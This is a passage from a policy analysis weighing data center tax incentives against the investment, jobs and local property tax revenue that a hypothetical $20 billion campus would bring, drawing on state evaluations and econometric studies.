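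The first evaluation for the State of Georgia, in 2022, called the Virginia study "highly rigorous" and adopted its 90% figure because Georgia had too little data of its own. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) used records of 34 Georgia data centers that had used the exemption or applied for it, along with a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states. Its statistical model, which accounts for competing exemptions in nearby states, produced an estimate of 30%.

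They project that in 2026 Georgia will recover about 8 cents in other state taxes for each dollar it forgives. Recovery rises in proportion to p, so even a but-for share of 90% would return only about 25 cents, and the exemption would still lose money for the state budget. They also estimate that the exemption generates $2.86 of value added per dollar forgone, but value added includes company profits, which may leave the state. The result can therefore depend as much on how an evaluator defines B as on p.

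For Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd estimated that the but-for share fell from 50% in the program's first years to 24% by about 2024. They compared changes within each state over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as climate, and controlled for electricity prices, wages and the supply of labor. The main weakness is that they didn't have employment figures for each data center, so they estimated them from floor area. States may also adopt exemptions when they expect the industry to grow, and the model would credit some of that growth to the exemption.

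The two estimates based on national data for this industry are 24% and 30%, near the top of Bartik's range. At 30%, the example campus would have to be worth $7.25 billion to justify its package. A negotiator who wants to assume 90% should have evidence about the particular project.

### The subsidy beside the investment

In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, a study of counties that received their first large data center, Bahar and Wright (2026) compared state tax incentives with construction spending. For ten states that publish the cost of their incentives, they divided each state's yearly cost among the counties in their sample and added up ten years of each county's share, discounted at 3%. They divided that total by construction spending, which they assumed to be $1,500 per square foot. State incentives came to about 2% of construction spending in the median hyperscale county and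 62% in the median colocation county.

They say the gap is consistent with power and fiber deciding where hyperscale campuses go, while tax breaks may matter more to colocation companies and smaller operators. In their Brookings summary of the research, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they say more firmly that power, land and fiber, "not" tax breaks, drive hyperscale siting. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, and they acknowledge in the paper that it cannot answer whether subsidized facilities would have been built elsewhere without the subsidy. Both percentages are also rough, because each county's share of its state's total is an assumption, and Virginia's total includes revenue lost in Northern Virginia, which the sample leaves out.

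The 2% figure is also a poor guide to an AI campus, because construction spending excludes servers and the exemption is mostly a tax break on servers. Calculated the same way, the example campus's sales-tax exemption is about a third of its $5 billion construction spending. An exemption that large could plausibly change where a hyperscaler builds, even if the average exemption of the past decade did not.

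### Power first, taxes later

Companies and their critics agree that a data center site must meet some basic requirements before cost matters. Bahar and Wright list four: high-capacity power, fiber-optic lines, land that can realistically get a permit, and water if the cooling system needs it. Power comes first. A large campus needs a connection to high-voltage transmission lines, usually 345 kilovolts or more, and a county without that connection faces years of utility planning. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, who study US data center locations, similarly treat local permits and an electricity purchase agreement as the conditions for building anywhere.

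According to Justice and Shepherd's Minnesota report, companies consider tax incentives in the last phase of choosing a site, after narrowing their list by natural hazards, infrastructure and electricity prices. Industry contacts told Justice and Shepherd that an incentive may not "seal the deal" but that its absence can "kill the deal". On this account, a tax break rarely gets a state onto the short list, but companies may drop a state that doesn't offer one.

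Delay can cost a company more than the tax would. The example campus's $15 billion of servers lose about $250 million of value in each month of their five-year life. If they sat idle waiting for power, the loss would exceed the $900 million tax saving on the first purchase in less than four months. A company that can postpone its server order avoids that loss but earns nothing in the meantime. A site with power available a year earlier can therefore be worth more to the company than one with a full exemption, and the tax break determines the choice only between sites that are ready at about the same time.

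The industry's case that it needs the subsidy is strongest when developers are choosing between neighboring states with similar power prices and land. George Mason University (2022) reported that industry experts believed many developers would stop considering Virginia if it ended the exemption. In 2024, company representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting the exemption expire would hurt the state, and said they compare costs over 15 to 20 years. These opinions are informed, but the people who hold them have billions of dollars at stake. JLARC noted that Northern Virginia's other attractions might reduce the risk of letting the exemption expire.

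Property tax may matter more when counties in the same state compete for a data center, because it is one of the few differences between counties that often share a utility, a grid and a sales-tax rule. Chesterfield, Henrico and Prince William counties in Virginia all cut their tax rates on data center equipment. The but-for share of such a cut could be high for one county but would be close to zero for the state, because the campus would otherwise have gone to another Virginia county. However, the companies JLARC interviewed in 2019 mentioned local property tax less often than the sales-tax exemption.

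### Why states keep matching each other

In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia. When the company seemed to lean toward Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million to Apple over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened its own exemption the next year, partly to compete. Virginia had been the seventh state to adopt one, in 2008, and by 2019, 28 states had them. A third of the states with exemptions also lowered their eligibility requirements between 2012 and 2016.

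A simple case shows why this is hard to stop. Suppose two states have equally good sites, the example campus is worth $4 billion over ten years to whichever state gets it, and the sales-tax exemption costs $1.8 billion. If both states make the same offer, each has a 50% chance of getting the campus. If only one offers the exemption, it wins. The table gives one state's expected value.

| | The other state offers nothing | The other state offers the exemption |
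|---|---|---|
| This state offers nothing | $2 billion | $0 |
| This state offers the exemption | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

Offering the exemption is better in both columns, so both states offer it. Each then expects $1.1 billion instead of the $2 billion it would expect if neither offered it. The combined difference of $1.8 billion goes to the company, which would have built in one of the two states anyway. The but-for share is 100% for a state facing a rival's offer, since it would lose the campus without the exemption, but zero for the two states together. Evaluators in one state can therefore correctly find that an exemption works even though the country as a whole gets nothing for it.

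The result depends on the value of the campus. If it were worth $3 billion, neither state would gain by making the first offer, but each would still match the other's offer. This may be why exemptions are much easier to adopt than to repeal.

Justice and Shepherd attribute the fall in the Minnesota estimate from 50% to 24% to neighboring states that loosened their own rules, so Minnesota's exemption no longer set it apart. If Minnesota alone repealed its exemption, it could lose more than 24% of its projects, because its neighbors would still offer exemptions. The loss could be much smaller if they all repealed together.

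*Data Center Equipment* (2016), by Washington State's legislative auditors (JLARC), recommended that legislators keep the exemption but periodically check whether its benefits exceeded its cost, given the competition from other regions. If states competed by all making offers on the scale of Wisconsin's to Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, incentives would exceed 30% of all state and local tax revenue, according to *Reforming Economic Development Incentives*.

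### Evidence from places that cut the tax break

A columnist at Cardinal News argued in June 2026 that ending Virginia's exemption was the only sure way to learn whether it was a giveaway, but a drastic one. He preferred to judge it by JLARC's figures, in which each dollar of exemption produces $6.10 of personal income. An analyst has to decide how much of the industry came because of the exemption before crediting income to it, so the ratio can't show that companies would leave without the exemption.

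Several states have since begun something close to the experiment. Ohio and Arizona, for example, no longer grant new exemptions, so the useful evidence will be how many new projects choose them over the next year or two, compared with neighbors that kept their exemptions.

Maine's legislature passed the country's first statewide moratorium on new data centers in spring 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million conversion of a closed mill in Jay into a data center, according to Fortune (2026). She then signed a separate law that bars state tax incentives for data centers. If the Jay project goes ahead without those incentives, it will be one example of a data center that did not need them.

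Earlier cases are hard to interpret. Econsult Solutions (2019) argued for a larger exemption in Pennsylvania, noting that the state's share of the industry's jobs had fallen from 3.8% to 2.8% since 2008 and that its tax refunds were capped at $5 million a year. But the refund law dated only from 2016, and the industry was clustering in Northern Virginia throughout the period for reasons that had little to do with Pennsylvania's taxes.

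Virginia has unintentionally run a partial test. Its exemption expires in 2035, and as of JLARC's 2024 report, only Amazon had secured a longer one. Exempt purchases still rose steeply. Companies may expect the legislature to extend the exemption, but they have been willing to build with about ten years of guaranteed tax relief, half of what Texas promises its largest projects.

Existing campuses are also harder to drive away than new ones. Taxing replacement servers would cost the example campus's owner $2.7 billion over twenty years, but moving would cost $5 billion for new buildings and plant. The owner would probably stay, though it might keep its old servers longer or put the next expansion in another state.

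Taxing data center purchases at a low rate would test whether projects need the full exemption, with less risk than repealing it. JLARC estimated that a 1% tax would have raised about $160 million for Virginia in fiscal 2023. If companies kept bringing projects to the state despite the tax, the legislature could raise the rate and see whether they continued.

A county can test whether a single project needs the subsidy by looking at what the company has already done. A developer that has bought the land, signed for power and ordered transformers has mostly made its decision, and a tax break granted at that point is unlikely to change it. A developer still comparing sites should be able to name the others and show when each could have power. If a rival site would get electricity two years later than the county's, the county probably doesn't need to match the rival's tax offer.

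## Estimating the jobs

To justify its package, the example campus would probably have to be worth billions of dollars more than the taxes it would ordinarily owe. Officials usually expect jobs to supply much of the difference. But a job figure in an announcement can mean any of four things: the jobs the company guarantees in its contract, the people it will employ on the site, the much larger number of people contractors will employ during construction, or the change in total employment in the county. The on-site staff may be larger or smaller than the guarantee. County employment can rise by more than the on-site staff if the campus creates work elsewhere in the county, or by less if the campus hires people away from local employers who can't replace them.

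### What companies guarantee

*Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) counted 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers in Texas. The companies guaranteed 465 jobs, an average of 14 per data center. In return, cities and counties gave up more than $1 billion, or at least $2.15 million per guaranteed job, not counting the state's sales-tax exemption. About half of the agreements had no job requirement.

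These sites probably employ more than 465 people, because companies have good reason to promise fewer jobs than they expect to create, so that they keep their tax breaks if hiring falls short. If the example campus guaranteed all 150 of its jobs, the $375 million abatement would cost $2.5 million per guaranteed job, close to the Texas average. If it guaranteed only 14, that figure would be about $27 million, although the same number of people might work there.

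State requirements are low too. Texas requires 20 permanent jobs before it grants its sales-tax exemption. When Senator Juan Hinojosa asked at a legislative hearing how many jobs a data center creates, the witness did not know but said that "some of them have difficulty achieving the 20" (Red River Radio, 2026). The largest projects need 40 jobs, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Texas to end the exemption. The example campus could hire 40 people instead of 150 and keep its whole state tax break. Ohio requires a yearly payroll of $1.5 million, which 15 people earning $100,000 each would meet.

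### Who works there afterwards

A finished data center needs technicians to replace failed equipment, electricians and mechanics for the power and cooling systems, and guards. Bahar and Wright put the operating staff of a typical hyperscale campus at 50 to 200 people. In rural areas the figure is often below 100, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* JLARC's 2024 study found that contract workers make up about half of the staff at a typical Virginia data center, so a guarantee that covers only the company's own employees would leave out many of the people on site.

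The size of an investment is a poor guide to how many jobs it will create. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, cost more than $2.5 billion and has created more than 300 operations jobs, according to a trade-magazine version of Bahar and Wright's research. *Artificial Jobs* (2026), a report by Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, cites Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in data centers with 800 permanent jobs. Near Harlingen, Texas, the developer Eneus Energy expects to invest more than $14 billion and create about 360 data center jobs, The Texas Tribune reported.

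| Project | Permanent jobs | Investment | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | 300 | $2.5 billion | $8 million |
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana | 300 | $10 billion | $33 million |
| Eneus Energy, near Harlingen, Texas | 360 | $14 billion | $39 million |
| Anthropic, several sites | 800 | $50 billion | $63 million |
| Example campus, with servers | 150 | $20 billion | $133 million |
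| Example campus, without servers | 150 | $5 billion | $33 million |

The example campus has few workers for its total cost, though some of the announced investments may leave out servers. But its 150 jobs fit Latitude Media's estimate for the most automated sites. A company building something similar might well promise 300 jobs, which would halve every cost per job.

### Construction work

Most of the work comes before the campus opens. Meta's Nebraska project had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak, close to JLARC's figure for a single building in Virginia. Peak numbers overstate the total amount of work because crews grow and shrink as construction moves from foundations to wiring. A better measure is the job-year, which is one person working for a year. If an average of 1,000 people worked on the example campus for five years, they would put in 5,000 job-years, which the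 150 permanent staff would take about 33 years to match.

Much of that work may not be new to the area. In Texas, each data center opening added about 195 non-residential building construction jobs in the host county, far below the peak headcounts, according to the economist Michael Hicks in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. This was the only clear gain he found. He points out that a concrete crew may work on houses, utility lines and a data center in the same quarter. A crew that moves from a housing site to the data center adds nothing to total construction employment.

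An early version of Bahar and Wright's study, dated May 2026, gives similar reason for caution. Six years after the first large data center opened, construction employment was up 11% in the host county but only 0.3% in the commuting zone, the group of counties within which most people travel to work. Bahar and Wright attribute the difference to the work being concentrated at one site, which makes the gain small relative to the whole region's construction industry. Contractors taking crews from nearby counties could also produce this pattern. However, total employment in neighboring counties did not fall, so the host counties do not seem to have gained mainly at their neighbors' expense.

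### How forecasts turn 150 jobs into thousands

Most job forecasts for data centers come from input-output models, which are built on a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. An analyst enters the project's payroll and purchases, and the model estimates three kinds of jobs. Direct jobs are on the site. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as the firm that services the chillers, and at the suppliers' own suppliers. Induced jobs are at the shops, restaurants and clinics where all these workers spend their wages.

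The job estimate depends on how much money stays in the area. If each dollar spent in the county leads to another r dollars of spending there, one initial dollar produces total spending of 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). That is $2 at r = 0.5 and $1.25 at r = 0.2. A rural county has few firms that can service chillers or install fiber, so most of the money leaves at once. A forecast for such a county that uses a big city's value of r will overstate the gain.

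JLARC estimated in 2024 that data centers contribute 74,000 jobs a year to Virginia's economy. That figure includes suppliers' workers and the jobs that depend on workers' spending, and most of the benefit comes from construction. The operators that claimed Virginia's exemption reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal 2025. The two figures can both be right because they count different things. A county can't estimate its own share by dividing 74,000 by the number of data centers in Virginia, because the total depends on years of continuous building in one region.

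These models count gross jobs, meaning all the jobs connected with a project. Net jobs are gross jobs minus those lost elsewhere because of the project. Suppose the example campus hires 150 people, 100 of them from other employers in the county. If those employers can't fill the vacancies, the county gains 50 net jobs, but the model still reports 150 direct jobs, plus indirect and induced jobs. Hicks explains that input-output models in effect assume an unlimited supply of workers. That approximation is reasonable where many people are unemployed, but not for electricians during a building boom.

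A careful gross forecast can be modest. Hicks cites a 2019 study for the Greater Omaha Chamber that estimated 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs for one data center. The company behind the Eneus project forecasts about 1,000 jobs, but its website does not explain what the 640 or so outside the data center would be. If they are indirect and induced jobs, the company is assuming 1.8 of them for each data center job. The Texas Tribune reports that the company says its projections are not guarantees.

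### What happened in counties that got data centers

Economists can estimate net jobs by comparing counties that got data centers with counties that did not. But companies choose counties that are already doing well. In Bahar and Wright's sample, private employment in the future host counties grew by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, before any of them had a large data center, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. A simple regression attributes a 15% rise in employment to data centers. When Bahar and Wright matched the counties on their earlier growth, the estimate fell to about 4%. The main studies differ mostly in how they try to correct for this earlier growth.

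Hicks used quarterly data for 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024. His main method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a county's employment after a data center opened and subtracts the change in counties without one. This works only if employment in both groups was growing at the same rate beforehand. He found no statistically significant job gain in the information industry or its data-processing branches. Two of the data-processing estimates, 46 and 153 jobs per opening, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

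Employment in the narrow category that covers data centers jumped around the time of an opening, but employment in the information industry as a whole did not grow. Hicks concludes that losses elsewhere in the industry offset the gain. Since 2010, telecommunications carriers have lost 294,000 jobs nationally while data processing has gained 256,000, and some of the shift may be the same jobs counted under a new industry code.

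Hicks could not use his main method for total employment, because host counties were already growing at a different rate. A second method, which followed employment for two years before and after each opening, showed no net growth. This makes gains of several thousand jobs per data center unlikely, but the method could easily miss a smaller effect, such as 150 extra jobs in a county as large as Dallas. Hicks recommends that states suspend their incentives because jobs can't justify them, but he acknowledges that data centers may bring in useful tax revenue.

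**Metropolitan and rural counties.** *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison for counties across the country. It found that employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years after a county's first data center opened and by about 3.5% in the longer term. Wages rose by 5%. The gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1%. In other counties the effect on jobs and wages was negligible, although unemployment fell slightly, according to Georgia Tech's account of the research.

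Yue and Zeng think the reason is that metropolitan counties already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, while a rural campus brings them in from outside. This is plausible, and it matches the way r works in an input-output model. But if companies pick counties that are about to grow, the comparison will count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the data center. This is most likely in and around successful cities.

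In the May version of their paper, Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compared each one with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without large data centers whose employment had followed the same path in earlier years. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards. After six years, total private employment was 4% to 5% higher than in the synthetic controls, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county. Employment in the information industry rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale campuses, which was roughly 290 jobs because these counties had few to begin with. It did not rise in counties with only colocation sites.

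Several of their checks weaken the result for total employment. They assigned imaginary opening dates to 300 counties without a large data center and ran the same calculation. The gaps in these counties were often as large as the gap in the real host counties, so the test could not rule out chance. For any single county, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 9% to a gain of 19%. Counties with one data center gained more in total employment (5.8%) than counties with several (2.5%), which would be surprising if the data centers caused the gain.

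The updated Brookings summary draws on about 1,500 facilities and compares places where a data center opened with places where a company announced one and then canceled it (52 projects). This is a better comparison because the canceled sites had also passed the company's screening for power, land and fiber. Data processing employment rose by 56% over ten years, and telecommunications employment rose by 43%, though the telecommunications gains occurred only in hyperscale counties. These increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. The summary no longer reports a rise in total employment. Wages did not change, while home prices rose by 2% to 5%, which is bad for renters.

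The 52 cancellations are few, and they were not random. A company may drop a project because the local economy has weakened, which would make the completed projects look better than they were, or because residents of a fast-growing county objected, which would make them look worse. Even so, the estimated gain of 100 to 200 jobs is about the size of one campus's staff. A note on the May version, Bahar and Wright's *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), attributes the growth in data-processing jobs to the operator's own staff. If that also holds for the revised estimates, most of the measured gain is jobs at the data center itself.

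In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate data center growth that was unrelated to a county's own prospects. They used a shift-share design, multiplying a county's historical suitability for data centers by the industry's growth in other countries. They measured suitability by the county's distance to a long-haul fiber node and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. The reasoning is that growth in Chinese data center revenue can't be a response to the economy of a county in Iowa, so any growth it predicts there has causes outside the county.

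They found that when a county's cumulative data center revenue rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level, total employment rose by 3.9% and data-processing employment by 29% between 1995 and 2020. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate for total employment fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The gain in construction employment disappeared, but the gain in data processing remained.

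The method depends on the assumption that fiber lines and college graduates affect later growth only through data centers. That is hard to believe, because educated cities prospered for many reasons during this period. Bahar and Wright ran into this problem with their own shift-share design, which was based on high-voltage substations. When they tested it on industries that data centers should barely affect, it also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, so they then relied on it only for the direction of the effect. Another version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* uses different measures of suitability, including terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build. Those measures do not systematically predict county growth before the data center boom, which is reassuring, and the estimated effect on total employment is still positive.

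| Study | What it compares | Total employment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties with and without data centers | No measurable gain | Could miss a gain of a few hundred jobs |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center, against similar counties | Up 3.5%, but negligible outside metropolitan areas | Companies may choose counties that are about to grow |
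| Bahar and Wright, May version | Host counties and synthetic counties | Up 4% to 5% | Fails the imaginary-date test; since revised |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Completed and canceled projects | No total reported; 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | Only 52 canceled projects |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with more and less predicted data center growth | Up 3.9% for a 2.7-fold rise in revenue | Not significant within states |

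### Why the results differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Hicks estimated the effect of each opening, while Yue and Zeng followed a county from its first data center onward and counted any that came later. About half of the counties in Bahar and Wright's May sample had two or more large data centers. A percentage from a study that follows counties this way describes the effect of a county's entry into the industry, which may mean a decade of continuous building. A single campus could have a much smaller effect.

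The studies also differ on rural areas, probably because they define "rural" differently. Yue and Zeng found almost no gain there, while Bahar and Wright's May version showed a larger gain in rural counties (5.6%) than in urban ones (3.3%). That version counted the smaller half of its sample as rural, and the median host county had about 100,000 private jobs, so many of its "rural" counties were probably small cities or suburbs that Yue and Zeng would class as metropolitan. Yue and Zeng's result is the better guide for a farming county.

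The largest estimates are also hard to reconcile with the number of people who work at these sites. Bahar and Wright cite research that found each new manufacturing job supports about 1.6 other local jobs, and each high-tech job about 2.5. The median host county in their May sample had two large data centers. If each had 200 workers, a gain of 4,400 jobs would require ten other jobs for every person on site, four times the high-tech figure. Continuous construction could account for some of the gap, and growth that would have happened without the data centers probably accounts for much of the rest.

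The cost per job depends on the job estimate. In the May version of their paper, Bahar and Wright counted about 4,000 new jobs in the median county and concluded that states paid about as much per job as in other incentive programs, which typically cost $25,000 to $50,000 per job. With 200 jobs instead of 4,000, the cost per job would be twenty times higher, between $500,000 and $1 million.

None of the studies provides much evidence about campuses as large as the example. Alvarez and colleagues' data end in 2020, and the employment data in the other studies with known dates end in 2024. Bahar and Wright describe a typical hyperscale campus as costing $500 million to $2 billion, at most a tenth of the example's $20 billion. Bigger campuses take longer to build, which should increase construction work, but their staff does not grow in proportion to their cost.

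### A range for the example campus

Given these problems, starting from the on-site staff is safer than applying a percentage to the county's employment. Suppose D people work on the site, a share d of them leave local jobs that stay empty, and each on-site job supports m other jobs in the county. The county's lasting net gain is D × (1 − d + m) jobs. The ranges for d and m below are judgments based on the evidence above.

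| | Rural county | Metropolitan county |
|---|---|---|
| On-site staff (D) | 150 | 150 |
| Share whose old local jobs stay empty (d) | 0 to one-third | 0 to one-third |
| Other jobs per on-site job (m) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Lasting net jobs | 100 to 225 | 100 to 525 |
| Ten-year package per net job | $9.7 million to $21.8 million | $4.1 million to $21.8 million |
| Net jobs due to the subsidy, at a but-for share of 30% | 30 to 68 | 30 to 158 |

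The upper limit for a metropolitan county uses the high-tech figure of 2.5, which is generous for a site that buys most of its equipment elsewhere. The rural limit of 0.5 allows for some local spending, even though Yue and Zeng found almost no spillover outside metropolitan areas. Bahar and Wright's revised estimate of 100 to 200 jobs falls within both ranges. If the campus had 300 workers, all the job figures would double.

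The same number of new jobs matters more in a small county. In a rural county with 10,000 jobs, 100 to 225 more would raise employment by 1% to 2.3%. In a metropolitan county with 200,000 jobs, even 525 more would raise it by less than 0.3%. Applying Yue and Zeng's 4.1% estimate to that metropolitan county would give 8,200 jobs, or 55 for every person working at the campus. Some workers will commute from other counties, so residents will not hold all of the new jobs.

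Construction jobs belong on a separate line because they are temporary. An average of 1,000 workers for five years would provide more work than the lasting jobs do over two decades in the rural case, but contractors would bring in many of those workers from elsewhere. Hicks's figure of 195 extra construction jobs per opening is the best available estimate of the gain in the host county, though it comes from smaller projects. A developer that forecasts more should be able to name the local firms it will hire or the suppliers that will move to the county.

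## Estimating the local tax revenue

Data center workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, according to JLARC, so the 150 people at the example campus would earn about $15 million in total. The ordinary property tax on the buildings and plant is $50 million a year. Even if every job went to a resident who would otherwise have no work, the tax would be more than three times the wages. When a host community gains a lot from a data center, the gain usually comes from tax revenue.

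The site also needs few public services. Officials in the five Virginia counties with the most data centers told JLARC that the industry puts little demand on roads and schools because it employs few people. A typical data center has one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. If all 150 workers at the example campus moved in from elsewhere with one school-age child each, and schooling cost $15,000 per child a year, the schools would spend $2.25 million more a year, less than a twentieth of the tax on the buildings. This estimate leaves out the water pipes, roads and power lines that the campus itself needs, which can be expensive if the developer doesn't pay for them.

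### Two taxes on one site

Local governments tax a data center as two kinds of property. Real property is the land, the building and anything permanently attached. Personal property is the movable equipment, mostly servers. The two often have different tax rates, and servers lose value much faster than buildings.

Whether a data center's property is taxed as real estate or as equipment can depend on a lease. Virginia law counts generators, chillers, batteries and on-site substations as real estate. But if a tenant installed them and may remove them when the lease ends, the county taxes them as the tenant's equipment, according to Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). In 2025 the rate for this equipment was $3.70 per $100 of value, compared with about 91 cents for real estate, but the equipment's taxable value falls over the years to a tenth of its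 original cost.

Some states, including Ohio and Illinois, don't tax business equipment, so local governments there can collect property tax only on a data center's land and buildings. Frederick County, Maryland, is seeking a property tax on data center equipment. Its agreement with a developer requires the company to publicly support a future state law that would create one, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

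Where equipment is taxable, assessors seldom inspect it and instead multiply its original cost by a percentage that falls as it ages. DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a notice from a tax consultancy, gives the schedule for Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than any other county. Since January 2026, Loudoun has valued data center computers at 60% of cost in the first tax year after purchase, then 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% and finally 5%. The old schedule started at 50% and fell by ten percentage points a year. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1* reported that the county made the change after a consultant compared its percentages with market values. Over five years, the new schedule brings in about 7% more from the same servers, with a larger share in the first year.

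### The example campus over ten years

The table applies Loudoun's new schedule to the $15 billion of servers and the example's 1% rate to both the servers and the buildings. The buildings keep their $5 billion value throughout. In the main case, the owner replaces all the servers after year 5 at the same price. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Buildings | Servers | Total tax | Total after an 80% abatement | Total tax if the owner never replaces the servers |
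|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 28 | 140 |
| 2 | 50 | 67.5 | 117.5 | 23.5 | 117.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 19 | 95 |
| 4 | 50 | 22.5 | 72.5 | 14.5 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 13 | 65 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 28 | 57.5 |
| 7 | 50 | 67.5 | 117.5 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 19 | 57.5 |
| 9 | 50 | 22.5 | 72.5 | 14.5 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 13 | 57.5 |
| Total | 500 | 480 | 980 | 196 | 777.5 |

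Tax revenue averages $98 million a year, about half the $200 million that 1% of the announced $20 billion would yield. Under Loudoun's schedule, the servers' taxable value averages $4.8 billion, or 32% of cost. It would average $9 billion if they lost a fifth of their original price each year. Tax returns from neighboring Prince William County suggest that 32% may be a little high. Data center companies there reported equipment, including some furniture and fixtures, that had cost $21.1 billion and had a taxable value of $5.9 billion, or 28% of cost.

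The timing of the purchases affects the budget as much as the total does. If the owner delayed the replacement by a year, local governments would collect $57.5 million in year 6 instead of $140 million, and they could do nothing to prevent the $82.5 million shortfall. If the owner instead bought $3 billion of servers every year, the server tax would level off at $48 million a year. A campus built in phases comes close to this pattern, and a county may prefer one for that reason alone.

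The tax rate matters even more. Loudoun taxes real property at $0.805 per $100 and data center equipment at $4.15, according to Blue Ridge Leader. At those rates the example campus would owe $414 million in year 1, $103 million in year 5, and about $2.4 billion over ten years, five-sixths of it from the servers. JLARC found that Virginia localities would collect anywhere from $0.4 million to $10.8 million over five years from the same $150 million of computers, because some counties had cut their equipment rates to attract the industry. The Tax Foundation (2025) also found that the yearly tax on an identical $1 billion data center varied widely among 12 cities.

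### What an abatement leaves

If all of the example campus's local governments forgave 80% of the tax on buildings and servers, the share that El Paso rebates, they would collect $196 million over ten years and give up $784 million.

If the but-for share is 30%, as estimated for Georgia, the local governments could expect 70% of $980 million, or $686 million, without the abatement. Offering it would therefore cost them $490 million on average, and it would raise their expected revenue only if the but-for share were above 80%.

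Developers often offer a community payment alongside the abatement. The Federation of American Scientists says the community fund should receive at least as much in total as the abatement saves the developer, but few deals come close to that. Cedar Rapids expects to rebate about $529 million to its data center developer, which will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project. In other agreements the Federation collected, Lancaster, Pennsylvania, gets $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund, and Festus, Missouri, gets $40 million over ten years. Payments of that size would replace 3% to 5% of the revenue the example campus's hosts give up.

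Unlike tax revenue, a payment is a fixed sum that the company can't appeal and the city doesn't have to share with other local bodies. A community can sometimes get both. In St. Louis, the developer agreed to seek no tax abatement and to pay almost $16 million on top of its taxes, which the city projects at $432 million over ten years.

### What established hosts collect

*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun expects $1.3 billion in data center tax this year. *Data Center Alley has lessons to teach. Is metro Atlanta listening?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that data centers make up about 4% of the county's commercial parcels but pay nearly half its property taxes. In the article, Buddy Rizer, who heads the county's economic development office, says a data center has more than three times the taxable value per square foot of the next most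 valuable kind of development. Loudoun has spent the money on schools and roads and cut its property tax rate by about 30% over the past decade.

Estimates of Loudoun's dependence on data center taxes differ because they use different denominators. JLARC found that data centers supplied 31% of local tax revenue in fiscal 2023. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts the share at almost 40%, and Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a set of slides from a local group, puts it at 45%. NetChoice's *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026), a leaflet from a technology trade group, says data center tax equals over 95% of the county's operating budget. That figure probably excludes school spending, the largest item in most county budgets.

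Opponents of Virginia's sales-tax exemption say that it costs much more than the property tax the data centers pay. That comparison is fair for the state as a whole, but Loudoun County keeps its property tax, while most of the forgone sales tax would have gone to the state. That may be why a county and the state legislature can disagree about the industry.

Prince William is a younger market and publishes better figures. It collected $465.9 million from data centers in 2025, up from $22.9 million in 2016. Of the 2025 total, taxes on real estate brought in $221.8 million and taxes on computers $218.1 million. The county taxed computers at $1.25 per $100 of taxable value until 2019, then raised the rate every year, to $4.15 in 2025 and $4.50 for 2026. Between 2019 and 2025, revenue from data center computers rose almost elevenfold. The rate rose 3.3 times and the taxable value 3.2 times, so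 the higher rate contributed about as much as the growth of the industry.

Companies kept building after Prince William County raised its tax rate, and ten new buildings opened in 2025. A rural county can't assume it would get the same result, because Prince William has the fiber, power and customers of the world's largest data center market. Prince William could raise its rate only because it had not agreed to keep the low one for twenty years.

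JLARC's study covers five Virginia counties with fairly mature markets: Loudoun, Prince William, Mecklenburg, Henrico and Fairfax. Data centers supplied between less than 1% and 31% of these counties' local revenue in fiscal 2023, with Prince William at 7%. Loudoun collected more than Prince William mainly because its market was three times as large. Rural Mecklenburg, where Microsoft has a campus, used its data center revenue to build schools, and Henrico put some of its own into a housing trust fund.

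Smaller communities generally collect less. Leesburg, a town inside Loudoun, is using $2.96 million from its own data center equipment tax in this year's budget, about half of it for paving, according to *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. NetChoice says that a single data center in New Albany, Ohio, generated $3.9 million in local tax. In Georgia, the average project in a study for state auditors was worth nearly $2.3 billion and would pay almost $28 million a year in property tax, Capitol Beat reported. That is about 1.2% of its value, before any dispute over the valuation.

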